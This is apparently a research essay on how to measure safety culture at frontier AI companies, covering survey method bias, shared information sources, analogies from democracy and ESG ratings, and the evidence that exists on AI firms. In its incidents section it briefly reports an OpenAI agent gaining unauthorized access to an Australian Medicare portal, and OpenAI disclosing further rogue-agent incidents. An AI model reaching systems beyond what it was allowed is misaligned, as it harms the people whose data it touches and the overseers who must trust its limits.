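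If this were correct, a low correlation between a survey and an interview would partly result from the change in method, and researchers who discounted the correlations within the survey would be discarding good evidence. But Schmitt and Stults report that Campbell and O'Connell returned to the question in 1982 and found the most support for the view that a shared method exaggerates correlations between related traits. A survey of AI companies could help check this by including a trait with no plausible connection to safety culture. If that trait also correlated with the others, the additive model would be more credible.

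### What the remedies leave behind

Podsakoff and colleagues recommend designing studies to prevent the problem, and using statistical corrections only for a specific bias that researchers can identify and measure. Even the design remedies are incomplete. Donaldson and Grant-Vallone (2002), in *Understanding Self-Report Bias in Organizational Behavior Research*, used data on several traits and methods over time and concluded that traditional controls did not adequately prevent bias in employees' reports.

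The most effective remedy is to use separate respondents, so that one person's mood, halo or wish to be consistent can't affect both scores. Researchers can also do this within a survey. One study divided each workplace into seven groups and asked each group about a different aspect of the workplace's climate. Splitting respondents this way makes each average noisier. If the nuclear survey had divided its 46 or so respondents per site among nine factors, each average would have rested on about five people. Using separate respondents also doesn't remove pressures that colleagues share, such as fear of criticizing the company. Nor does it remove the effect of shared information, since colleagues may be repeating the same official account of an incident.

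Time gaps have a smaller effect. In the meta-analyses that Podsakoff and colleagues examined, correlations between answers from the same occasion were usually 1.2 to 1.4 times as large as those between answers from different occasions, though in one category they were slightly smaller. Gaps of three weeks to a month reduced correlations appreciably, but a gap of an hour did not. A longer gap gives moods time to pass and memories of earlier answers time to fade, but it is unlikely to change a habit of agreeing, a shareholding or a well-founded fear. The company may also change during the gap. If it dismisses a critic between the survey and the interviews, the results may differ because each accurately describes the company at the time.

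A short distraction may sometimes work as well as a longer time gap. Rubenstein, Kammeyer-Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *On the efficacy of psychological separation to address common method variance*, interrupted a survey with a mentally demanding task. Interruptions of at least 7.5 minutes lowered several correlations about as much as a time gap or separate sources did. An earlier account of the research, in Podsakoff and colleagues' review, shows that the effect was inconsistent. A 7.5-minute task was enough for 20 of the 39 relationships tested, but a 10-minute task was enough for only 12. The task could reduce the urge to be consistent because it interrupts a respondent's train of thought, but it gives a frightened employee no reason to be more candid.

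A marker variable is a question that resembles the others in format but should be unrelated to them, such as how satisfied people are with their phone number. If the answers correlate with the safety scores, the researcher treats that correlation as the effect of the method. The simplest correction subtracts the marker's correlation from the correlation of interest and divides the result by one minus the marker's correlation. In the invented example, a perfect marker would correlate at 0.25 with the other survey scores, and the correction would reduce 0.358 to 0.144. This is the correlation the survey scores would have if they contained only the trait and random error.

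A marker question about people's opinion of their phone number would pick up habitual agreement but miss the pressure to protect the company, because nobody is afraid to answer it honestly. If the marker's method loading were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the correction would reduce the correlation of 0.358 only to 0.266. Job satisfaction would be closer to the sensitive subject but could not serve as a marker, because it may have a real connection with safety culture.

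Researchers could instead measure a suspected cause directly, for example by asking whether respondents hold shares, and check whether the correlations change when they control for it. This would test the inference about equity, although in a small team the answer might help identify a respondent. It would work less well for fear of retaliation. That fear is one of the main reasons people don't raise concerns, so controlling for it would remove part of the trait the survey is supposed to measure.

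Promising staff anonymity addresses their fear if they believe the promise. It doesn't correct for the halo effect or an honest but overly favorable view of their employer. Podsakoff and colleagues also cite research suggesting that complete anonymity makes people more willing to admit to undesirable behavior but less careful and accurate. An interview can't be anonymous in the same sense, because the interviewer is talking to the employee.

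A researcher could estimate how much anonymity matters by randomly giving half of each team an anonymous questionnaire and the other half a confidential one with an identifying code. If the anonymous half described the company much less favorably, fear would be a likely reason, and the interviews would probably be too favorable as well. If the two halves gave similar answers, staff might have nothing to hide, or they might not believe either questionnaire was safe.

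## How can shared information make separate sources agree?

Campbell and Fiske quoted the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who argued that a historian becomes confident about a past event when the sources are "numerous and independent" and agree. Ten chronicles that all copied an eleventh would be numerous but not independent. Measures of safety culture can have the same weakness. A survey, an interview and an outside rating may use different formats and people but all depend on one leaked memo, news story or company statement. A report, event or person that several measures depend on is a common information source.

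Separate sources can agree because people know, or think they know, the same things when they answer. Shared method variance, by contrast, comes from how researchers obtain a score, so most remedies for it don't help here. A researcher can question different people, in different formats, a month apart, and still get the same account if they all read the same article. Even the best data in Campbell and Fiske's paper had this weakness, since the assessment staff who agreed closely with the students' teammates had already seen the teammates' ratings.

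### One memo, three scores

Suppose a researcher at a fictional AI company warns her manager in January that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. She hears nothing back, and in March she writes an internal memo about it. Someone leaks the memo, and a newspaper runs the story in April.

In May, staff receive a survey with the statement "When staff reported a concern about catastrophic risk, the company dealt with it promptly." Most have never reported such a concern or seen how one was handled. They know only the case in the newspaper, so many disagree with the statement.

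In June, an interviewer talks to employees who didn't take the survey and asks each about a concern that someone on their team reported. One employee has no example from his own team, so he talks about the memo. The interviewer has read the story too and finds his account convincing. She gives the company 1 out of 5, the score for "nobody replied".

In July, an outside rater who has never met anyone from the company scores it from public documents. He finds the newspaper story and gives the company a low mark for its response to warnings.

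All three methods now agree, but they all rely on one person's account. If her manager did investigate the warning in February and forgot to tell her, all three scores are wrong for the same reason. She may even have filled in the survey and been the newspaper's source.

Good news can spread in the same way. If a chief executive announces that the company delayed a model for safety reasons, employees may repeat this to an interviewer, and an outside rater may cite the announcement, although neither the employees nor the rater knows why the model was late.

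### Why the matrix may miss it

Shared information changes correlations across companies when news coverage is more favorable to some companies than to others. In this invented example, each score is again a sum of parts, with an information part in place of the method part. A survey and an outside rating both measure two traits, response to warnings and willingness to raise concerns. The traits correlate at 0.3, every score has a trait loading of 0.4, and the two methods otherwise have nothing in common.

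Without shared information, the two scores for response to warnings would correlate at 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Now add information with a loading of 0.6, which contributes 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, to the correlation between any two scores that it affects:

| Shared information | Response to warnings, survey and rating | Different traits, survey and rating | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
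| General reputation, affecting every score | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| News about response to warnings only | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The effect of a general reputation is fairly easy to spot. If staff and raters think of a company as responsible and rate it higher on everything, its reputation acts like a shared method. The margin stays at 0.11, and the researcher would be suspicious of a baseline of 0.41.

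News about one trait, like coaching staff on one topic, raises only that trait's entry on the validity diagonal. The trait itself supplies only 0.16 of the 0.52 correlation between the two scores. Because 0.52 is far above the baseline of 0.05, the result still looks like excellent convergent and discriminant validity.

If people still remember the story when a researcher asks them again, each score will also have a reliability of 0.52, and Spearman's formula will raise the correlation to 1. The survey and the rating would be measuring the same thing, but more than two thirds of what they share would come from news coverage.

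The two methods agree much better about response to warnings than about willingness to raise concerns, where the correlation is still 0.16. This may be because the respondents and raters had read the same information, or because response to warnings is easier to observe. The correlations can't show which explanation is right, so a researcher has to find out what both groups had read.

### When the shared information is true

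The memo may be accurate. If the company does ignore warnings, people who read about the memo in a newspaper have learned something true, and it would be odd to call their agreement spurious. Part of what the example treats as information would then be the trait itself.

If the same memo reaches a researcher through a survey, an interview and a rating, counting it three times is a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memo is four times as likely to emerge from a company that ignores warnings as from one that handles them well. Three independent pieces of evidence of that strength would together be 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, times as likely at the company that ignores warnings. The single memo is still only four times as likely, even though three sources repeat it.

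Usually sources overlap only in part, because staff have read the story but also have some experience of their own. A standard formula shows how many independent sources such a group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between their errors. The formula assumes that the sources are equally reliable and that every pair of errors has the same correlation.

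With five sources and an error correlation (r) of 0.6, the effective number of sources is 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5. Averaging the five cuts the error variance to 68 percent of that for a single source, compared with 20 percent if their errors were independent. Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. Averaging two sources with unrelated errors would therefore reduce the error variance more than averaging a hundred of these.

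The correlation between the errors, r, is hard to find because nobody can observe the errors directly. The correlation between the scores is no substitute because it also reflects the trait. In the memo example, the scores correlate at 0.52 and the errors at 0.43.

### Experts who rate democracy

Political scientists have tried to estimate such errors because they, too, study something nobody can measure directly. Many rely on experts who score each country's level of democracy. Bollen (1993), in *Liberal Democracy*, divided the variation in these scores into validity, random error and systematic error, and found systematic error in all but one of the measures. Bollen and Paxton (1998), in *Detection and Determinants of Bias in Subjective Measures*, showed that researchers can get the benefits of a multitrait-multimethod design from less complete data. They applied the approach to democracy,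 the reputations of graduate programs and job evaluations.

Bollen and Paxton (2000), in *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy*, then extended the analysis to 1972–1988. They used eight ratings of political liberties and democratic rule, made by three judges. Raymond Gastil and Leonard Sussman both worked at Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries' freedom, and Arthur Banks ran a separate archive. In every year, a model that allowed each judge his own consistent error fitted the ratings better than a model without such errors. These errors accounted for nearly 40 percent of the variation in Banks's ratings of how competitive nominations were, and for roughly 10 percent in several other ratings.

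The estimates for 1979 to 1981 imply a correlation of about 0.79 between Gastil's and Sussman's errors. Bollen and Paxton point out that the two men were at Freedom House at the same time and could discuss their ratings. If these correlated errors were their only ones, the two judges would count as about 1.1 independent judges, although their random errors would raise that figure a little. The correlation may come from similar outlooks rather than similar information, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

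In the 2000 paper, Bollen and Paxton also tested whether the errors came from the information available to the judges. They counted how often each country appeared in a newspaper index, a news digest and a television news index. Across 81 countries in 1980, these counts had almost no relationship with any judge's errors. The kind of country mattered more. In a larger sample for the same year, Gastil's error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower for Marxist-Leninist countries and Banks's was about 0.8 higher, with other characteristics held constant. Bollen and Paxton's explanation is that judges are kinder to countries they feel closer to.

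This is some evidence that the judges' outlooks mattered more than their sources. But Bollen and Paxton measured how much coverage a country received, and two judges could rely on the same misleading article even about a country rarely in the news. More basically, the model can detect only errors that differ between judges. If one false report had misled all three, the model would have attributed their shared error to the country's actual level of democracy.

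The same applies to an index that Bollen built in 1993. It had a squared correlation of 0.96 with the model's democracy factor and almost no correlation with the judges' separate errors. But the factor consists of whatever the judges have in common, including any errors they share. Bollen and Paxton acknowledge that judges can agree without being accurate, and that they could not assess accuracy without further information.

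More recent data show that agreement can build up over time. Elff and Ziaja (2018), in *Method Factors in Democracy Indicators*, compared 23 measures from four sources, covering 157 countries between 2006 and 2014. A model that assumed the sources had no errors of their own scored 0.83 for countries' average ratings but only 0.52 for year-to-year changes, on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. Adding an error for each source raised these scores to 0.90 and 0.86. The sources therefore largely agreed about which countries were more democratic, but much less about when a country had changed.

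Elff and Ziaja suggest that the organizations may be "guessing until convergence", where one organization notices a change in a country and adjusts its scores, and the others follow if the change seems to last. The others might follow because they have seen more evidence from the country, or because they have seen the first organization's scores. The final ratings would look the same either way, but the agreement would be new evidence only in the first case.

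### Agencies that rate companies

The environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that investors use resemble outside ratings of safety culture. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies' overall ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. To find out why the agencies disagreed, the researchers sorted their 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labor practices and corruption. On average, 56 percent of the disagreement arose because agencies measured the same category differently, 38 percent because they covered different categories, and 6 percent because they weighted the categories differently.

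Two of the ratings, KLD and MSCI, came from the same company and probably used very similar data. Differences in measurement made up only 17 percent of their disagreement, while differences in coverage made up 81 percent. One would expect two raters with a common information source to disagree mainly about what to include. These percentages are shares of the disagreement, so they don't show that KLD and MSCI agreed more closely overall than other pairs did.

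Credit ratings are a more extreme case, with a correlation of about 0.99 between agencies. Berg and colleagues say credit ratings agree much more than ESG ratings because creditworthiness is more clearly defined, as the probability of default, and because companies' financial reports follow more mature standards. The second reason suggests that the agencies agree partly because they read the same accounts. If a company's accounts were false, the agencies could all be wrong together.

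Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a company that did well in one of an agency's categories tended to do well in that agency's other categories. The company being rated explained 22 percent of the variation in category scores. Including each agency's overall view of each company raised this to 38 percent. When the researchers also accounted for how each company did in each category, the agency's overall view still added 15 percentage points. Adding so many terms to a model explains some variation by chance, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller.

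One possible cause is that analysts specialize in companies, so an analyst's general opinion of a company affects its score in every category. Another is that some agencies give a poor score whenever a company leaves a question unanswered. Either would show up in a matrix as higher correlations between different traits rated by the same agency.

The rater effect normally makes agencies disagree, because each has its own view of a company. But if their analysts formed those views from the same press coverage, the effect would make the agencies agree. Some of the 22 percent that agencies and categories have in common could therefore reflect the companies' reputations rather than their conduct. Berg and colleagues didn't test this, but they warn that averaging several agencies' ratings may not remove the errors, because the errors aren't random.

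### What good news does to insiders' accounts

Employees may be as vulnerable as outside raters, even though they can see for themselves how their company works. Many studies had found that successful groups describe themselves more favorably, for example as more cohesive, and some researchers concluded that cohesion helps groups succeed. In *Attribution of the "causes" of performance*, the psychologist Barry Staw (1974) proposed another interpretation, that people who know their group has succeeded may infer that it must have had the qualities of a successful group.

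Staw's experiment, published in 1975, tested this on groups of students who worked together on a task for 30 minutes. According to McElroy (1979), in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research*, Staw told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and told the others that they had done badly. Students who heard good news described themselves, their fellow members and the group more favorably, although their groups had not performed better. Because Staw assigned the news at random, it must have caused the difference.

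The students had known each other for only half an hour, so they had little besides the news to go on. Downey, Chacko and McElroy therefore repeated the experiment with groups that had an established history. McElroy reports that the news again changed how members described their groups, and that a shared history did not reduce the effect. These were still student groups, and an engineer with five years at a company has seen much more of it than these students had seen of their groups. But the result counts against the idea that familiarity alone protects people from this error.

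A survey and a company's records could agree because staff already know about the events in the records. In the American nuclear study, staff answered the survey partway through 2010, so some may have inferred from that year's shutdowns that their managers had been careless.

The news Staw gave participants changed their descriptions of many qualities at once. In a matrix, it would therefore act like a general reputation, which the researcher could detect. The experiments do not show how much news about a single quality, such as the company's response to warnings, would change descriptions of other qualities.

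### Tracing and separating the sources

A researcher can begin by recording where each score came from. After the survey statement about warnings, respondents could say whether they had seen a case themselves, heard about it from a colleague or read about it. Interviewers could ask "How do you know?", and outside raters could list the documents they used for each score. The researcher would then trace each account and document to its origin, because two articles and a podcast may all be based on one memo.

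This lets researchers recalculate the correlation using only answers based on first-hand knowledge. If it stayed near 0.52, the memo would have independent support. If it fell to about 0.16, the news had probably produced most of the agreement. The correlation could also fall because few employees have first-hand knowledge of any warning, and an average of a few answers is noisy. People also forget where they learned things, so some answers reported as first-hand may come from the news.

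Blinding helps with records and outside ratings. Someone could remove the company's name and identifying details from its log of concerns before the coders read it. Coders may still recognize a famous incident, so the researcher should ask them afterwards which company they thought it was and compare the scores of those who guessed correctly with the rest. Each coder could also score one trait at every company instead of every trait at one company, so that a coder's general opinion of a company is less likely to affect all its scores. These methods don't help with the survey, because staff know where they work.

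If a company surveys its staff regularly, a news story about its conduct will sometimes appear between two rounds. Both rounds should then ask about the same past period, such as the previous calendar year. The conduct in that period can't have changed, so a fall in the scores must reflect what staff have since learned or come to feel, or chance. Score changes at companies that had no publicity show how much answers drift anyway. The earlier round gives a better estimate of how well the methods agree independently, but its answers aren't necessarily more accurate, because the story may have told staff something true that they hadn't known.

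A researcher could use Staw's method to test outside raters without waiting for a leak. All the raters would receive the same file on a company, but a random half of the files would also include a real news story. The difference between the two groups' scores would show how much the story affected the ratings.

The most useful check on all these scores is a record that nobody else has seen, such as the company's dated log of replies to concerns. An auditor could wait to open it until the survey, interview and outside scores were final. Entries from before the leak are best, because managers may reply faster once journalists are watching. For a similar reason, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Electoral Democracy With Observables*, use observable facts to measure democracy without coders' bias.

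An independent record can still measure the wrong thing. Bollen and Paxton note that voter turnout is a largely objective number but reflects much that has nothing to do with democracy. Similarly, a company may reply slowly because a concern is difficult, not because it is careless. The log also stops being independent once the company publishes it, because staff and journalists will read it and their opinions the following year will partly depend on it.

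## What does the existing evidence on AI companies show?

Nobody seems to have published a multitrait-multimethod matrix for AI companies. The existing evidence consists of surveys, press interviews, company documents and outside ratings, which different people produced for different purposes. Evidence belongs in a matrix only if it describes one trait at one company over a known period, and a second method covers the same trait at the same company. Very little of the published material meets both conditions.

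### Staff surveys

The most relevant survey is one that AIWI and Coventry University are running for staff at six frontier developers. It has a five-minute core and a ten-minute extension. AIWI doesn't appear to have published any results by early December 2026, so the number of respondents is unknown.

When the results appear, AIWI won't rank the companies, and outsiders may struggle to do so because staff don't have to name their employer. If 100 people responded and 40 left the employer question blank, the other 60 would average ten per company, and they might be less afraid than those 40. AIWI also invites staff to book an interview, but an employee who did both the survey and an interview would be giving the same opinions twice.

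A cautious employee might also hesitate over the privacy terms. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" at the top of its page, but says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to detect impostors. The two statements may well refer to different kinds of metadata.

A survey by Movchan Agency, reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), found that 82 percent of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity. The equity figure is some evidence that holding equity makes staff less frank, at least in front of colleagues.

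The 82 percent figure is harder to interpret because the question covered safety, capability and accuracy together. Someone who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass counts the same as someone who hid a worry about biological weapons. The figure also describes AI workers in general, so nobody can compare it with a particular company's record.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. It describes good practice as an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its notes on reporting culture mention no such survey at any of the nine companies, though some may run one and keep the results private.

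### Press interviews

The most recent interviews come from Mills's November 2026 article on Anthropic and OpenAI. Her sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

That last fear is close to one of the traits in the matrix, putting safety before release speed. The belief that the models are too dangerous is a judgement about the models, so staff at a very careful company might hold it too. Open argument among employees about whether to continue training could even be a sign of a healthy culture.

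Mills conducted journalistic interviews rather than structured ones. A reporter looks for people who know something important and are willing to talk, asks each about what they know, and leaves out whatever isn't news. This is a good way to find disputes that a company would rather keep private. But contented employees have less reason to talk to a reporter, and Mills also spoke to people outside Anthropic and OpenAI. She mostly describes the two companies together, so her article can't be used to score them separately.

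Workers had voiced similar fears more than two years earlier. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report by the firm Gladstone AI, which described significant concerns among workers at some of the leading companies. A co-author told Perrigo that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". The report is now mainly of historical interest because the companies have changed so much. For example, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. The similar fears in 2024 and 2026 could mean that a problem has persisted, or that worried employees are always the most likely to talk.

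In academic interviews with AI engineers, Alessia Vlasceanu found that they knew and cared about ethical risks but worked in organizations where "raising concerns costs you professionally", as she wrote in *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, her summary for the University of Manchester. This matches the Movchan survey and may be the closest agreement between a survey and interviews in this field.

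Both studies suggest that speaking up has bad consequences for many people who work on AI, but their findings agree less than they appear to. Testing for a correlation would require scores for several companies, to check whether interviewees describe a penalty at the same companies where survey respondents stay silent. Vlasceanu also studied AI ethics in general, which includes much besides catastrophic risk.

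### Whistleblowing policies and non-disparagement terms

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, from 0 to 10, and averaged the results. It drew most of the items from international standards and added some about AI. These are its scores for five companies, with some of what the institute and AIWI recorded about how each has treated critics:

| Company | Whistleblowing policy | Score | Treatment of critics |
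|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public | 5.7 | Renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Not public, but described to the institute | 5.6 | An engineer claims that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against military work, which Google disputes |
| OpenAI | Public | 5.4 | Threatened the vested equity of leavers who criticized it, under terms that became public in 2024 |
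| Meta | Summarized in public | 4.7 | Obtained an order that stops a former director from promoting her critical memoir |
| xAI | Not public, but described to the institute in 2025 | 1.0 | No retaliation case listed, but staff leaked a project that asked them to record their faces to train its model |

Alibaba Cloud and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The institute gave 0 points wherever it had no information, so a company with a low score may have a poor policy or an unpublished one. Mistral, for instance, states that it has a formal whistleblower policy.

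The top three companies have nearly equal overall scores but differ widely on individual criteria. OpenAI received full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, while Anthropic received zero for both. Anthropic received full marks for letting investigators and anonymous reporters write to each other, and OpenAI received zero. Which policy is better for an employee depends on whether they worry more about being ignored or being identified.

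All nine companies scored zero for regularly measuring how well their reporting systems work, for instance by tracking the share of reports that are anonymous. A matrix would need that share to measure willingness to raise concerns.

Non-disparagement terms are agreements not to criticize a company. In the best-documented case, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing one, which put about $2 million of his equity at risk. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* cites a LessWrong post for the claim that the same terms had already bound more than 500 former employees for life. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it now uses such clauses only in mutual agreements, where the company makes the same promise. It also said that its confidentiality clauses can limit some public statements but not reports to regulators. The two accounts describe different periods, so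 both may be right.

In a more recent case, an emergency arbitration ruling forbids Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging Meta, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta says she violated an agreement she signed when she left. Other employees who are considering speaking out may well take note, although the dispute isn't about catastrophic AI risk.

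Several other cases in the institute's notes are even further from AI safety. In the Alibaba case, an employee accused her manager of sexual assault in 2021 and later lost her job. In one of the Google cases, a sales employee reported a manager's behavior toward clients, and a judge has since dismissed her claims. These cases may show how a company treats complaints in general, but a company could handle harassment badly and technical warnings well, or the reverse.

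Non-disparagement terms can also distort the other methods. If one company binds its former staff and another doesn't, interviews with former staff will make the first company look better than it should.

### Incidents and leaks

The incident with the clearest dates occurred on June 18, 2026, when an OpenAI research model gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the government, the model accessed both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

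OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10 that its agent had got into a Medicare portal 84 days earlier. The prime minister said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI didn't discover the intrusion until mid-August, when it was reviewing older activity after a separate incident, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). It therefore took roughly 58 days to notice the intrusion and another 26 to tell the government. The delay in noticing reflects how well OpenAI monitored its models, and the delay in reporting reflects how open it was. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating first, and it accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

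The Australian side was slow too. Staff there read OpenAI's email the next day but didn't ask the company for details until September 22. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra.

The 26 days would be a reasonable behavioral indicator if other companies had published similar dates. However, it would measure how quickly a company warns outsiders, and the matrix requires a measure of how a company responds to its own staff. The Medicare case would be relevant to that only if an employee had urged OpenAI to tell Australia sooner.

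OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). As with near misses, a high count may just reflect a thorough search. Ranking companies by published incidents would also reward those that publish nothing.

Counts of leaks to the press are hard to interpret for different reasons. Of the sixteen anonymous disclosures that AIWI collected from March 2025 to February 2026, six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. Larger companies have more people who could leak, and famous ones attract more reporters. AIWI selected its cases from public sources and didn't ask the companies for their side. If a company fixes a problem as soon as someone reports it internally, the case is unlikely to reach a journalist.

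The Future of Life Institute used press reports from much of the same period, but its record differs from AIWI's. It lists one leak at xAI and knows of no whistleblower or retaliation incident at Anthropic since the summer of 2025. AIWI's list includes a January 2026 case in which Anthropic engineers raised concerns internally about a Pentagon request to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The institute was looking for whistleblowers and retaliation, while AIWI was looking for any safety concern that reached a journalist anonymously. Neither record is necessarily wrong, but which one a researcher used would affect the scores of xAI and Anthropic.

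In February 2026, in one of AIWI's cases, insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents, and had used it to work out which employees could have leaked information to the press. Companies have legitimate reasons to investigate leaks, but this case affects how much the others can reveal about employees' concerns. If leaks became rarer after employees heard about the tool, that could mean that they had fewer concerns or that they were more afraid to disclose them.

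### Release decisions and promises to pause

A few reports describe companies putting safety before speed. Besides the pre-training delay that Anthropic described to Mills, OpenAI delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). But according to AIWI, insiders told journalists in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety evaluations of flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released.

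A delay is easier to interpret when it's clear who decided on it. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. Someone counting interrupted releases could mistake this for Anthropic's own decision. To interpret the count, an outsider would also need to know how many releases had an open safety question, and the companies don't publish that number.

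Changes to written promises are easier to trace. Experts who reviewed the companies for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic, for example, had promised to pause on its own if necessary and now promises only to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do.

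This is evidence about the priority of safety over release speed, but it hardly distinguishes the four companies from one another. Counting retreats would also favor any company that had never promised to pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat when companies revise their frameworks without recording and justifying each change.

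### What goes into the ratings

Composite ratings seem to offer what the other sources lack, which is a score for every company on the same scale. They combine several kinds of evidence, however, and some of them use the same evidence:

| Ingredient | AI Safety Index | Framework study | AIWI's case list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company answers | Survey of companies | None | None |
| Public documents | Policies, frameworks, model reports | Safety frameworks | Company and congressional records |
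| Press reports | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judgment | Seven outside experts | SaferAI's researchers | AIWI's choice of cases |

In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median score for risk governance, which includes risk culture, was 20 percent. The researchers caution that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

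That helps to explain why SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rated xAI so differently. SaferAI gave the company 75 percent on speak-up culture because its framework promises whistleblower protections, but the Future of Life Institute gave its whistleblowing policy 1.0 out of 10. The institute looked for details, such as a list of prohibited forms of retaliation or a deadline for answering reports, and found hardly any. Neither organization measured whether xAI's staff feel able to speak up.

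The institute's index also uses a survey, but companies fill it in about themselves. The institute sent it out in April 2026, and 16 of its 35 questions were about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. The answers are official statements that the companies knew the institute would publish, so they belong with the public documents rather than with staff surveys.

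Seven experts then graded the companies, each covering only some of the six subject areas. They had no fixed weights for the evidence within an area. The grade for governance and accountability covers the company's legal structure as well as whistleblowing. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

If we convert these letters to numbers in the usual American way, the nine companies' governance grades correlate with their whistleblowing policy scores at about 0.92. The institute didn't calculate this figure. The experts had the policy scores when they chose their grades, so the correlation isn't evidence that two methods agree. Much of it also comes from the gap between the four companies that described their policies in some detail and the five that disclosed little or nothing.

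The experts sometimes departed from the policy scores. They marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though its policy scored fairly well. They also noted that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba didn't match their policies. This suggests that policies are a poor guide to conduct, but the experts learned about conduct mostly from the press.

Ratings by different organizations also aren't always independent. SaferAI gave the institute the criteria and evidence for the institute's grades on safety frameworks, so it's unsurprising that Anthropic does best in both organizations' ratings. AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies. If AIWI's staff survey eventually agrees with the index, a researcher would have to check whether AIWI's ideas about good policy had influenced both.

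Successive editions of the index also overlap, so a company's doing equally well in two of them isn't independent confirmation. The Summer 2026 edition repeats material from Summer 2025, including its descriptions of Anthropic's legal structure and OpenAI's disputes over non-disparagement. Google DeepMind answered the latest whistleblowing questions by reporting no changes since the previous year, so its score of 5.6 is based on older answers.

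Changes between editions are also ambiguous. xAI fell from fourth place in the Winter 2025 edition to seventh in Summer 2026, when it failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began. The experts criticized its practices, including gaps in its testing for dangerous capabilities, but without a survey response they also had less to give it credit for. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also warns that its approach "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

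### The evidence by trait and method

This table sorts the evidence by the three traits in the proposed matrix. A cell is "usable" if it contains a score for at least one company that a researcher could compare with another method's score for the same trait. It is "not comparable" if there is relevant evidence but no such score, and "empty" if there are no published results. The table has no column for the ratings because they mix several kinds of evidence.

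| Trait | Staff surveys | Interviews | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to raise concerns | **Not comparable.** Movchan's results cover AI workers in general and several kinds of concern | **Not comparable.** Vlasceanu's interviews are about AI ethics in general | **Not comparable.** There are policies, legal terms and leaks, but no counts of concerns that staff raised internally |
| Priority of safety over release speed | **Empty** | **Not comparable.** Mills combines staff from two companies | **Not comparable.** There are a few delays, but no count of releases with open safety questions |
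| Response to warnings | **Empty** | **Not comparable.** Mills reports that some employees find executives out of touch, but gives no scores | **Not comparable.** The Medicare dates concern notice to a government, not warnings from staff |

None of the nine cells is usable, so nobody can yet calculate any entry on the validity diagonal for frontier developers. AIWI's survey could fill the top and bottom cells of the first column if enough respondents name their employer.

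Looser comparisons are possible for some companies. The most material is about OpenAI, especially on whether it puts safety before speed. Employees told Mills that they feared it wouldn't, although she doesn't separate OpenAI's employees from Anthropic's. 94.5 WPTI reports that David Robinson, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, criticized its culture in an essay and called for standards like those of the nuclear industry. However, OpenAI delayed a release and told Mills that it had adopted requirements that could slow future ones. These accounts don't necessarily conflict. A company could delay one model because its staff had complained, and the same staff could still doubt that it would delay the next.

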